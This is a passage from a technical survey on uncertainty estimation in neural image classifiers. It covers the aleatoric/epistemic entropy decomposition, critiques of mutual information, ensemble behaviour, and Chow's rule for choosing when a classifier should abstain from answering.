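The 2021 work also recombined the two kinds of uncertainty, using logit noise for the aleatoric part and an ensemble of four networks for the epistemic part. For a smaller network on ImageNet, logit noise alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, and so did the ensemble alone. Combining them raised accuracy to 79.5%, more than the sum of the separate gains, and cut the expected calibration error from 0.039 to 0.015. This is better evidence that the two components are complementary than the 2017 gain of a few tenths of a point, but it doesn't test whether each component tracks only its own kind of uncertainty.

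A separate noise level for each class still required many extra weights when there were tens of thousands of classes. *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2023) moved the noise back one more step, to the layer before the logits, whose width doesn't depend on the number of classes. In a large network for ImageNet-21k, the new method used 8% more weights than an ordinary classifier and raised top-1 accuracy by 2.4%, compared with 88% more weights and a 1.4% gain for the 2021 method. It also learned the temperature during training and scaled to a dataset of 4 billion images and almost 30,000 classes.

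Some applied work uses the noise as an uncertainty score. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) takes the 2020 method and measures aleatoric uncertainty by how much each class probability varies across the noisy draws, whereas Kendall and Gal reported an entropy. The two measures can differ widely. If the network predicts almost no noise but gives two classes 50% each, the draws are nearly identical and the variance is near zero, while the entropy is at its maximum.

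## The entropy decomposition and the theoretical case against it

Kendall and Gal split a variance into two parts. For class probabilities, most later work splits the predictive entropy instead. Suppose $M$ models, from an ensemble or from dropout passes, give one image the probability lists $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, with average $\bar p$. Adding and subtracting $\ln p^{(m)}_k$ inside the entropy of the average gives

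$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p^{(m)}_k \ln \bar p_k = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p^{(m)}_k \ln \frac{p^{(m)}_k}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

For each model, the inner sum of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that model's probabilities and the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Mutual information is therefore zero only when all the models give the same probabilities.

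If we pick one of the models at random and draw a label from its probabilities, mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the model would reduce uncertainty about the label. It is called mutual because the label would reveal the same amount about the model, on average. In the usual interpretation, knowing which model was right would leave only that model's own entropy, so expected entropy serves as the aleatoric estimate. Mutual information, the uncertainty that this knowledge would remove, serves as the epistemic estimate.

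The identity is standard information theory, and researchers attached the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to it in stages. Houlsby and colleagues used it in 2011 for active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples an annotator should label next. Their score, BALD, is the mutual information. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that BALD was meant for learning about the model's parameters, whereas later work uses the same number to describe uncertainty about the label. Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis stated that total uncertainty is aleatoric plus epistemic, and Gal, Islam and Ghahramani matched these words to the entropy terms in 2017, according to Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Papers also commonly credit the decomposition to Depeweg and colleagues,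 who published it for Bayesian neural networks in 2018.

### Three pairs of models with the same average

The case for the split is easiest to see with two classes and two models. The entropies below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Top-1 probability of average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
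| Opposed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Hedged | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Top-1 probability and predictive entropy depend only on the average, so they can't distinguish the three pairs. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the undecided pair to doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and the opposed pair to doctors who give contradictory ones. A patient might ask for another test in the first case and for a better-informed doctor in the second.

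The split also partly separates the smudged digit from the badger in the first section. The five networks that agreed about the digit have an expected entropy of 0.693 and zero mutual information. The five that disagreed about the badger have an expected entropy of 0.348 and a mutual information of 0.345, so the badger gets a much higher epistemic score. But about half of the badger's uncertainty counts as aleatoric even though the photograph is sharp, because the formula treats the entropy of each network's prediction as noise in the data.

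### Requirements for a measure of ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues set out the properties a sensible uncertainty measure should have and checked the entropy terms against them. With two classes, a second-order distribution is a distribution over the probability $\theta$ of one class. They require epistemic uncertainty to be zero when all the weight is on a single $\theta$, and greatest when the weight is uniform from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent knowing nothing. Epistemic uncertainty should also grow when the weight spreads out around the same average, and stay the same when the distribution shifts without changing shape.

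Mutual information fails the requirement about the uniform distribution, where it is only 0.19 nats and the other 0.50 nats count as aleatoric. It is greatest for the opposed pair, with half the weight on 0 and half on 1. Wimmer and colleagues object that a learner in this position has quite a lot of information, since it has narrowed the probability to either 0 or 1. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

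Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same case to argue that the word "epistemic" has no settled meaning. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would say it is at its maximum here. Others define it by the number of models not yet ruled out, and would say it is very low because only two remain. A third group measures how far an image is from the training data, and would need to know what the training set contained to judge this case.

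However, no measure could satisfy the full strict list of requirements. If $\theta$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then replaced with 1 with probability $\theta$ and with 0 otherwise, the average stays the same for every starting value. By the definition that Wimmer and colleagues use, this spreads the distribution out. The result is the opposed pair, with half the weight on 0 and half on 1. A measure that strictly grows with spread must therefore be higher for the opposed pair than for the uniform distribution, but the list also requires the uniform distribution to have the highest value. Under their weaker version of the spread requirement, the two must tie for the maximum.

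Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information violates the spread requirement, which is incorrect under their definition. Spreading the weight around a fixed average leaves predictive entropy unchanged and lowers expected entropy, because entropy is a concave function, so mutual information, the difference between the two, grows. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the critique, later stated correctly in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) that the measure never falls when the distribution becomes more dispersed around the same mean.

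The sideways requirement does fail. Two models that give a class 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, while two that give it 0 and 0.2 have 0.075, although the gap is 0.2 both times. This seems defensible. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that with plenty of data and two classes, mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{v}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of a class and $v$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. The same variance counts for more when the true outcome is nearly certain. Jain and Bates find this intuitive, since a model that is unsure about a nearly certain outcome has a lot of uncertainty to lose.

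Far from their training data, networks tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, for the reason in Gal and Ghahramani's sketch. Heiss and colleagues therefore argue that contradictory predictions like those of the opposed pair are usually a sign of an unfamiliar input, rather than of knowledge that the outcome has no randomness. They suggest treating any mutual information above the value for the uniform distribution as high, without reading much into differences above that level.

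The objection to expected entropy is harder to answer. Expected entropy averages the entropies of models that may all be wrong, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. For the hedged pair, it is 0.325, which is correct if either model is correct. But the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.693 if the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), and zero if the outcome is certain. The aleatoric estimate therefore includes epistemic uncertainty about how noisy the data are.

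Wimmer and colleagues use this to question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtraction leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, however noisy the data are. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and that this bound rises towards the true value as data accumulate. The argument requires epistemic uncertainty to start at its maximum, but mutual information does not start there.

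### Splits from other losses

Hofman and colleagues use a loss to answer the question about addition. A scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts, and it is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Suppose the label comes from one of the $M$ models, but nobody knows which. Total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting the average $\bar p$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting after learning which model is right. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is how much learning the right model would reduce the expected loss.

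The logarithmic loss, $-\ln p_y$ for the true label $y$, gives the entropy decomposition. The Brier loss sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The zero-one loss counts an error when the top class is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives the formulas for all three. The last column applies them to the hedged pair.

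| Loss | Total | Aleatoric (averaged over models) | Hedged pair: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $H(\bar p)$ | $H(p^{(m)})$ | 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 |
| Brier | $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | $1 - \sum_k (p^{(m)}_k)^2$ | 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32 |
| Zero-one | $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$ | $1 - \max_k p^{(m)}_k$ | 0.50 = 0.10 + 0.40 |

On this account, the parts add up because they are two stages of one expected loss. The opposed pair has the highest mutual information because learning which of its models is right would turn a coin flip into a certainty, whereas under the uniform distribution, learning $\theta$ would still leave 0.50 nats of entropy on average. Mutual information is a sensible measure of how much a forecaster would gain from knowing the true probabilities, which differs from how little the forecaster knows.

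The drawback is that the amount of each kind of uncertainty in an image now depends on the loss. The epistemic share for the hedged pair is 53% under the logarithmic loss, 64% under the Brier loss and 80% under the zero-one loss. But two models that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have zero epistemic uncertainty under the zero-one loss, despite a mutual information of 0.063, because both choose the same class and knowing which model is right would not change that choice.

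Hofman and colleagues found that the best loss depends on the task. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the epistemic estimate to pick out images from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes. For an ensemble, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.860, against 0.852 for the Brier version and 0.762 for the zero-one version. In active learning, the zero-one version did best, apparently because it selects examples where plausible models choose different labels. For abstention, they proved that total uncertainty under the loss the user cares about gives the best expected ordering, provided that the model's beliefs are accurate. Neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part alone is the right score for abstention, although researchers often use abstention to test both.

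### What the estimates did on images

None of this guarantees that a trained network's estimates are good. Wimmer and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared deep ensembles of ten networks with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a Gaussian distribution around its weights and draws ten sets of weights from it.

The first experiment varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. Total and epistemic uncertainty generally fell as the set grew, as they should. But in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate also started high and fell, even though the images were no less ambiguous. This is probably because networks trained on few examples were each unsure of their answers, but in similar ways, so little of their uncertainty appeared as disagreement. The drop in the aleatoric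 estimate was clearest on CIFAR-10 and very small for the MNIST ensemble, whose uncertainty was low from the start.

Lowering the image resolution raised the aleatoric estimate, again as expected. Epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed very low, even at 3 by 3 pixels, where accuracy had collapsed. Wimmer and colleagues had expected it to rise somewhat because the boundaries between classes become more complex. Its failure to rise seems a weaker objection than the one about training-set size, since a network can learn from thousands of tiny images that the classes are indistinguishable, and then has little left to learn.

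The ensemble and the Laplace method also gave different results on the same pictures. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on rectangles increasingly close to squares. A near-square is ambiguous, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. It did for the ensemble, but most of the increase for the Laplace method was epistemic. On irregular polygons, a shape missing from the training data, the increase for the Laplace method was again almost entirely epistemic, while both parts rose for the ensemble. Total uncertainty on the polygons was about five times higher for the Laplace method than for the ensemble. The amount and type of uncertainty reported can thus depend more on the method than on the picture.

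### Two words for many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute such results to confused vocabulary. They find that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean the entropy that a model's prediction would still have after infinite training data, the randomness in the process that produced the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, or the expected entropy of the current models. "Epistemic uncertainty" similarly can mean the uncertainty that infinite data would remove, the entropy of the model's parameters, or mutual information. Some of these quantities are equal in special cases, but a result about one need not hold for the others.

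Their replacement starts from a decision. Someone has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the outcome $z$, and $\ell(a, z)$ is the resulting loss. If $p_n$ is the model's prediction after $n$ training examples, its uncertainty is the loss it expects from the best available action:

$$h[p_n] = \min_a \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_n}\big[\ell(a, z)\big].$$

$h$ is the variance when the action is a single number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the action is a list of probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. The reducible part is the expected drop from $h[p_n]$ to $h[p_{n+m}]$ after $m$ more examples, which depends on the data collection method and how the model learns from the examples. Letting $m$ go to infinity gives a rigorous split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, but nobody can compute it in practice.

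Mutual information is then an estimate of the long-run reduction in predictive entropy, and possibly a poor one. In the hedged pair, the estimate is 0.368 nats. The actual reduction will be zero if the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the full 0.693 nats if the outcome is certain. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in simple models that allow exact Bayesian calculation. They found that the errors were large after few examples and shrank as the data grew. They add that in the small-data experiments of Wimmer and colleagues, it would have been more accurate to forecast that all of the predictive entropy would vanish.

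Yet mutual information worked better than predictive entropy for choosing training examples in their active-learning tests, even though it predicted the long-run reduction in uncertainty less accurately in those settings. They suggest that mutual information tracks how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. This short-run gain matters more in active learning because labels are added a few at a time. Mutual information can therefore be useful even though the usual explanation for it is wrong.

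Kirchhof and colleagues add a dispute about the choice of model. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error will remain even with infinite data, so one school calls it aleatoric. Another school disagrees because a curved model would remove the error. Heiss and colleagues reply that the inconsistency vanishes when the model is expressive enough, since a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any reasonable function.

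This reply answers the example of the line, and it is a fair point about modern vision networks, which are rarely too simple for their training data. It doesn't answer the rest of the argument, because training on a limited dataset may not find a good approximation even when one exists, and Wimmer and colleagues got their misleading aleatoric estimates on CIFAR-10 from neural networks. The reply also doesn't specify which additional data should count when people say that more data would reduce the uncertainty.

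### Uncertainty that more training data cannot remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) addresses that last question with a proof. In its setup, every input comes from region A or region B. A single hidden coin flip determines all the labels in region B, which are all 1 if the coin landed heads and all 0 if it landed tails. Labels in region A are fair coin flips independent of the hidden one. All training data come from region A, and the task is to predict a label in region B.

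The prediction is an even split, with a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats. Someone who knew how the hidden coin landed would have no uncertainty, so all of this entropy is mutual information and the aleatoric part is zero. The uncertainty is therefore entirely epistemic by the standard measure. A single label from region B would reveal how the coin landed, but a million more examples from region A would not. The standard definition counts uncertainty as epistemic only if more training data removes it, so this uncertainty is not epistemic by that definition, and no classification can fit both the measure and the definition.

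The badger is a similar case, since a network would not learn about badgers from more photographs of cats and dogs. Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind removes, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes. A user can't tell from high mutual information whether to collect more data or different data.

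A noisy version of the construction reproduces the hedged pair. If labels in region B match the hidden coin 90% of the time, expected entropy is 0.325 nats and mutual information is 0.368 nats, however much data comes from region A. Labels from region B reduce the mutual information quickly, to at most $0.6^k$ nats after $k$ labels, or 0.006 after ten. If a small share of the training data comes from region B, ordinary data collection also reduces it, but slowly. With one example in 10,000 from region B, Young's bound implies that the epistemic part stays above 0.09 nats for at least the first 7,800 examples.

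An obvious defence is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but argues that researchers' practice assumes the narrower meaning, for instance when they validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. Kendall and Gal did exactly that. Their own results also contain a possible example of the third category. Quadrupling the number of street scenes in training lowered epistemic variance on street scenes but not on indoor ones. (For their depth network, more training data did lower it on indoor scenes.)

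More data of the same kind can even increase the epistemic part. Young demonstrates this with two candidate models that behave identically where the training data lie and differ elsewhere. At a point just outside the data, mutual information rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the training set grew from 2 to 32 points. The increase is tiny, but it conflicts with defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more data.

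### What disagreement in an ensemble reflects

The discussion so far has treated mutual information as a property of an ideal Bayesian learner, but practitioners compute it from an ensemble. Young argues that an ensemble's disagreement depends on how the networks were trained, not on the ideal quantity.

At one extreme, engineers train networks on so many simulated problems that they all learn the best possible prediction. In the noisy construction, that prediction is (0.5, 0.5), because the hidden coin could have landed either way. Every network converges on it, so they stop disagreeing. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, and their mutual information dropped from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the correct value was 0.368 throughout. By then the ensembles resembled the undecided pair instead of the opposed or hedged models a Bayesian would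 want.

The other extreme is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all train on one fixed dataset. Young analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples. The data determine the weights in some directions and leave them free in others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes the free part, so each model keeps its random starting values in those directions. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is $\alpha^2 r^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting values and $r$ is the length of the part of a new input that lies in the free directions. The correct Bayesian variance is $\tau^2 r^2$, where $\tau$ is the scale of plausible weights before seeing data. Doubling the starting scale quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty, even if the data stay the same.

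This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the size of the estimate, but it matters less for ranking. Both formulas contain the same $r^2$, so in this model the ensemble ranks inputs correctly by epistemic variance, whatever the starting scale. Young also notes that practical ensembles fall between the two extremes, and neither proof covers a deep vision network directly.

Jain and Bates reach a more favourable view of ensembles by starting from the bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the training examples random weights and refits the model. The spread of the refitted models shows how much the result depends on the particular examples. Jain and Bates prove that mutual information computed from these models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. They then divide this mutual information into a part that comes from reweighting the data and a part that comes from the model's random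 starting weights and the order of the examples. A deep ensemble varies only the starting weights and the order.

In all four of Jain and Bates's tests, reweighting contributed less than training randomness. It contributed 11% as much on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles and 66% on a set of 900 skin-lesion photographs. Ordinary ensembles closely reproduced the contribution from training randomness, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of a theoretically correct estimator.

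The theory fits the measurements less well than that suggests. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data single out one best setting of its weights. Under those conditions, training should end at the same place every time, and all the spread should come from reweighting. In deep networks, most of the spread comes from training randomness instead, so they don't meet the conditions, and the proof doesn't establish that this larger part has the right size. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Their results agree with Young's that ensembles mostly measure the randomness of training. Jain and Bates even suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more effectively than more data, which is hard to reconcile with defining epistemic uncertainty as missing data.

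If the amount of disagreement is partly an accident of training, it can be adjusted afterwards. Heiss and colleagues do this with two numbers chosen on held-out examples. The first divides every network's logits, as in temperature scaling, and mainly changes the aleatoric part. The second scales each network's distance from the ensemble's average logits and mainly changes the epistemic part. On text classification, this reduced the average logarithmic loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. The two parts still can't be adjusted independently. When the average prediction is an even split, for example, total entropy is at its maximum, so raising one part must lower the other. Held-out examples of the familiar kind also don't show how much the networks should disagree about badgers.

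No adjustment can help when all the networks make the same mistake. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in another paper called *Position*, point out that an ensemble can measure disagreement only among the models it contains. They also show that the epistemic part cannot exceed $\ln M$ for $M$ models. For five networks, this limit is 1.61 nats, whereas predictive entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.91, so at least 5.30 nats of that maximum would have to count as aleatoric. They propose adding a third kind, domain uncertainty, by modelling which images are plausible.

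Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, express the same gap as a term missing from the entropy decomposition. They draw labels from a model's own predictions and measure how poorly the true probabilities predict those labels. Averaged over models, this loss is the sum of expected entropy, mutual information and a third term for the distance between the average prediction and the truth. If all five networks call the badger a dog with probability 0.99, the expected entropy is 0.056 and the mutual information is zero. Only the third term reflects the error, and it can't be calculated without knowing the right answer.

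## What decision theory says about top-1 probability and entropy

A user who only wants to catch a classifier's mistakes needs to rank images by their chance of being misclassified, regardless of whether the uncertainty comes from the image or the model. If the class probabilities are correct and all mistakes are equally bad, sorting images from lowest to highest top-1 probability puts the most likely mistakes first, and no other score can do better.

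### Chow's rule

Researchers call this result Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose that a mistake costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing an image to a person costs $c$. Let $p_{\max}$ be the top-1 probability. If the classifier answers, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}$, so that is also its expected cost. If it abstains, the cost is $c$. It should therefore abstain when

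$$1 - p_{\max} > c.$$

Each choice affects only one image, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each image also minimises the total loss. The proof does not depend on the number of classes. With $c = 0.2$, the classifier should answer when its top-1 probability is above 0.8.

Many users have a budget instead of a price. A clinic might have time to check 100 scans out of 1,000. The expected number of mistakes among the other 900 is the sum of their values of $1 - p_{\max}$. If one of the 900 had a lower top-1 probability than one of the 100, swapping the two would reduce that sum, so the clinic should check the 100 scans with the lowest top-1 probabilities. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved a general version. Whether the user fixes the price of abstaining, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage, the best policy is to abstain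 on the inputs with the highest expected loss, and only the threshold differs. (If several inputs sit exactly at the threshold, the policy may have to choose among them at random to meet the target.)

The same order is best for the two usual measures of a score. For AURC, the proof by Hofman and colleagues rests on a set of weights. If $e_j$ is the chance of error on the $j$-th most certain of $n$ images, then

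$$\text{expected AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j e_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

An image near the top of the list enters almost every average, so it has a large weight. For six images, the weights from top to bottom are 2.45, 1.45, 0.95, 0.62, 0.37 and 0.17. The weighted sum is smallest when the images with the smallest chances of error have the largest weights. For AUROC, *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that the most powerful error detector also applies a threshold to the chance of error. This detector catches the most errors for any share of correct predictions that a user is willing to flag by mistake.

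### Where entropy gives a different order

With two classes, entropy is just as good, because it ranks images in the same order. (Its slope with respect to the top-1 probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative for every $p$ above 0.5.)

With more than two classes, top-1 probability and entropy can disagree because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose a network gives one image the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and another (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats for the first image and $0.31 + 4 \times 0.23 = 1.23$ nats for the second, so a user who goes by entropy would reject the second image first. But the network's answer has a 50% chance of being wrong for the first image and a 40% chance for the second.

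Suppose a classifier sees 100 scattered images and 100 tied ones, and can pass half of the 200 to a person. If it ranks them by top-1 probability, it keeps the scattered images and makes about 40 mistakes, whereas if it ranks them by entropy, it keeps the tied ones and makes about 50. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this drop in accuracy, here from 0.6 to 0.5, the ranking error, and separate it from the errors that remain because some images are ambiguous.

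Many errors can remain. On this mixture, top-1 probability has an expected AUROC of about 0.55, and entropy about 0.45, which is worse than chance. Chow's rule guarantees the best available ranking, but that ranking may still be poor because no score can separate the tied images the classifier will get wrong from those it will get right.

### How much entropy can vary at one top-1 probability

The possible disagreement grows with the number of classes. Fix the top-1 probability at $m$, with $m$ at least 0.5. Entropy is lowest when all the remaining probability falls on one other class, and highest when it is spread evenly over all $K - 1$ others. This gives

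$$h(m) \;\le\; H \;\le\; h(m) + (1-m)\ln(K-1), \qquad h(m) = -m\ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m).$$

The upper limit is Fano's inequality, a standard result that *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) states in bits. Below $m = 0.5$ the upper limit still holds, but the lower one changes because the remaining probability, $1 - m$, is larger than $m$ and so cannot all belong to one other class. Entropy is then lowest when as many classes as possible have probability $m$ and one more class has the remainder. *Sharp Bounds on Arimoto's Conditional Rényi Entropies Between Two Distinct Orders* (2017) extends both limits to a wider family of entropies.

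| Top-1 probability | Lowest entropy | Highest, 10 classes | Highest, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 2.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 4.15 |

With 10 classes, an image with a top-1 probability of 0.90 always has lower entropy than one with 0.70, because its entropy is at most 0.54 nats and the other's is at least 0.61. With 1,000 classes, the order can reverse, because the entropy at 0.90 can reach 1.02 nats. That is higher than the 0.69 nats of an image split evenly between two classes, although the chance of error at 0.90 is a fifth as large.

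Information theorists often use such limits in reverse, to infer the chance of error from entropy. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists many results of this type. For 1,000 classes, the scattered image's entropy of 1.23 nats is compatible with any chance of error between roughly 12% and 68%.

These are extremes, and the highest values require a network to give hundreds of irrelevant classes the same small probability. If the network is usually unsure between only two or three classes, the two scores will mostly agree. Hofman and colleagues use this to explain why different scores have nearly the same risk curves on CIFAR-10. If they are right, differences are more likely to appear on datasets with many classes, where a network can spread probability over more of them.

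### Goals that suit other scores

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states Chow's rule for any loss. Under this rule, a classifier abstains when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from abstaining, so the score it uses depends on the loss.

Entropy suits a system that outputs all its class probabilities and is scored by logarithmic loss, because entropy equals the expected loss when the probabilities are correct. Minimizing that loss could be the right goal for a classifier whose probabilities feed into another program, such as one that combines them with readings from other sensors. Under this loss, the scattered image is the worse one to keep, because four times in ten the true class will be one the network gave a probability of only 0.1.

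The sum of squared probabilities suits the Brier loss, whose expected value is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Granese and colleagues derived the same quantity differently and based their error detector, DOCTOR, on it. They interpret it as the chance of error if someone drew the label at random from the network's probabilities. For the scattered image, a random draw would match the true class with probability $0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.40$, so the score is 0.60.

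| Loss | Score | Tied image | Scattered image | Reject first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | $1 - p_{\max}$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | tied |
| Brier | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | scattered |
| Logarithmic | entropy | 0.69 | 1.23 | scattered |

The squared score agrees with entropy here, but it is less sensitive to a long tail of unlikely classes because squaring makes small probabilities almost vanish. At a top-1 probability of 0.5, the squared score is at least 0.50, and its maximum rises only from 0.72 with 10 classes to 0.75 with 1,000, while the maximum entropy more than doubles. An image with 0.75 on one class and 0.025 on each of ten others has a squared score of 0.43, so both that score and top-1 probability rank it as safer than the tied image. Its entropy is 1.14, so entropy still ranks it as riskier.

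Granese and colleagues argue that top-1 probability discards potentially useful information because it ignores all the other classes. If the probabilities are correct, the rest of the list contains nothing more about the chance of error. DOCTOR's advantage, if it has one, must come from errors in the probabilities. The paper does give a guarantee for that case. With $g = \sum_k p_k^2$, the true chance of error lies between

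$$1 - \sqrt{g} - \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - g + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 2\sqrt{2D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's probabilities from the true ones. This guarantee is loose. Once $D$ reaches 0.125 nats, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limits rule nothing out. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives top-1 probability a tighter one. It places the true chance of error within $\sqrt{D/2}$ of $1 - p_{\max}$, and that margin is a quarter of $\Delta$. The theory behind DOCTOR therefore shows that the squared score is reasonable, without giving a reason to prefer it to top-1 probability.

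DOCTOR also has a second version, which flags an image when $1 - p_{\max}$ exceeds a chosen multiple of $p_{\max}$. This ranks images in the same order as top-1 probability, so the two scores should have the same AUROC. Granese and colleagues nonetheless report an AUROC of 0.685 for it on CIFAR-10, against 0.938 for top-1 probability. The gap must come from how the scores were computed.

Hofman and colleagues tested the match between loss and score with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts types of forest cover from map data. Each score did best when they measured performance by the loss it was matched to, and the choice of score mattered most when the loss counted wrong answers. Flagging unfamiliar images is one of the goals that fall outside this scheme, because a classifier can still label an unfamiliar image correctly.

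### When mistakes have different prices

Chow's rule in its simple form also requires every mistake to have the same loss. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives a separate threshold for each answer in the two-class case with unequal losses. Suppose the loss is 10 for calling a tumour healthy, 1 for calling healthy tissue a tumour, and 0.5 for asking a doctor. The expected loss of answering "tumour" is the probability of healthy tissue, so the classifier should give that answer whenever the tumour probability is above 0.5. The expected loss of answering "healthy" is ten times the tumour probability, so the classifier should answer "healthy" only when the probability of healthy tissue is at least 0.95.

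A scan with a tumour probability of 0.6 should therefore get an automatic answer, at an expected cost of 0.4. A scan with a 0.9 probability of healthy tissue should go to the doctor, because answering "healthy" would have an expected cost of 1. Top-1 probability and entropy both rank the second scan as safer. Neither score depends on which class each probability belongs to, so switching between them cannot help. Calculating the expected cost of each possible answer from the full list of probabilities solves the problem.

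### When the probabilities are wrong

Trained networks rarely give correct probabilities, but some of these errors are harmless. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the optimal decision depends only on which class is most probable and whether its probability passes the threshold. If abstaining costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so top-1 probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Franc and colleagues likewise require only that a score rank inputs correctly by expected loss. A network that overstates every top-1 probability but keeps their order still identifies the best images to reject, although a threshold of 0.8 can then accept images that should be rejected.

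Errors in the probabilities change the ranking when they differ between groups of images. Suppose a network's answers of "dog" at 0.90 are right 70% of the time, while its answers of "cat" at 0.85 are right 85% of the time. Top-1 probability then ranks the "dog" answers as safer, although they are twice as likely to be wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and that they proposed using several thresholds related to the classes. A higher threshold for "dog" than for "cat" would correct the example above.

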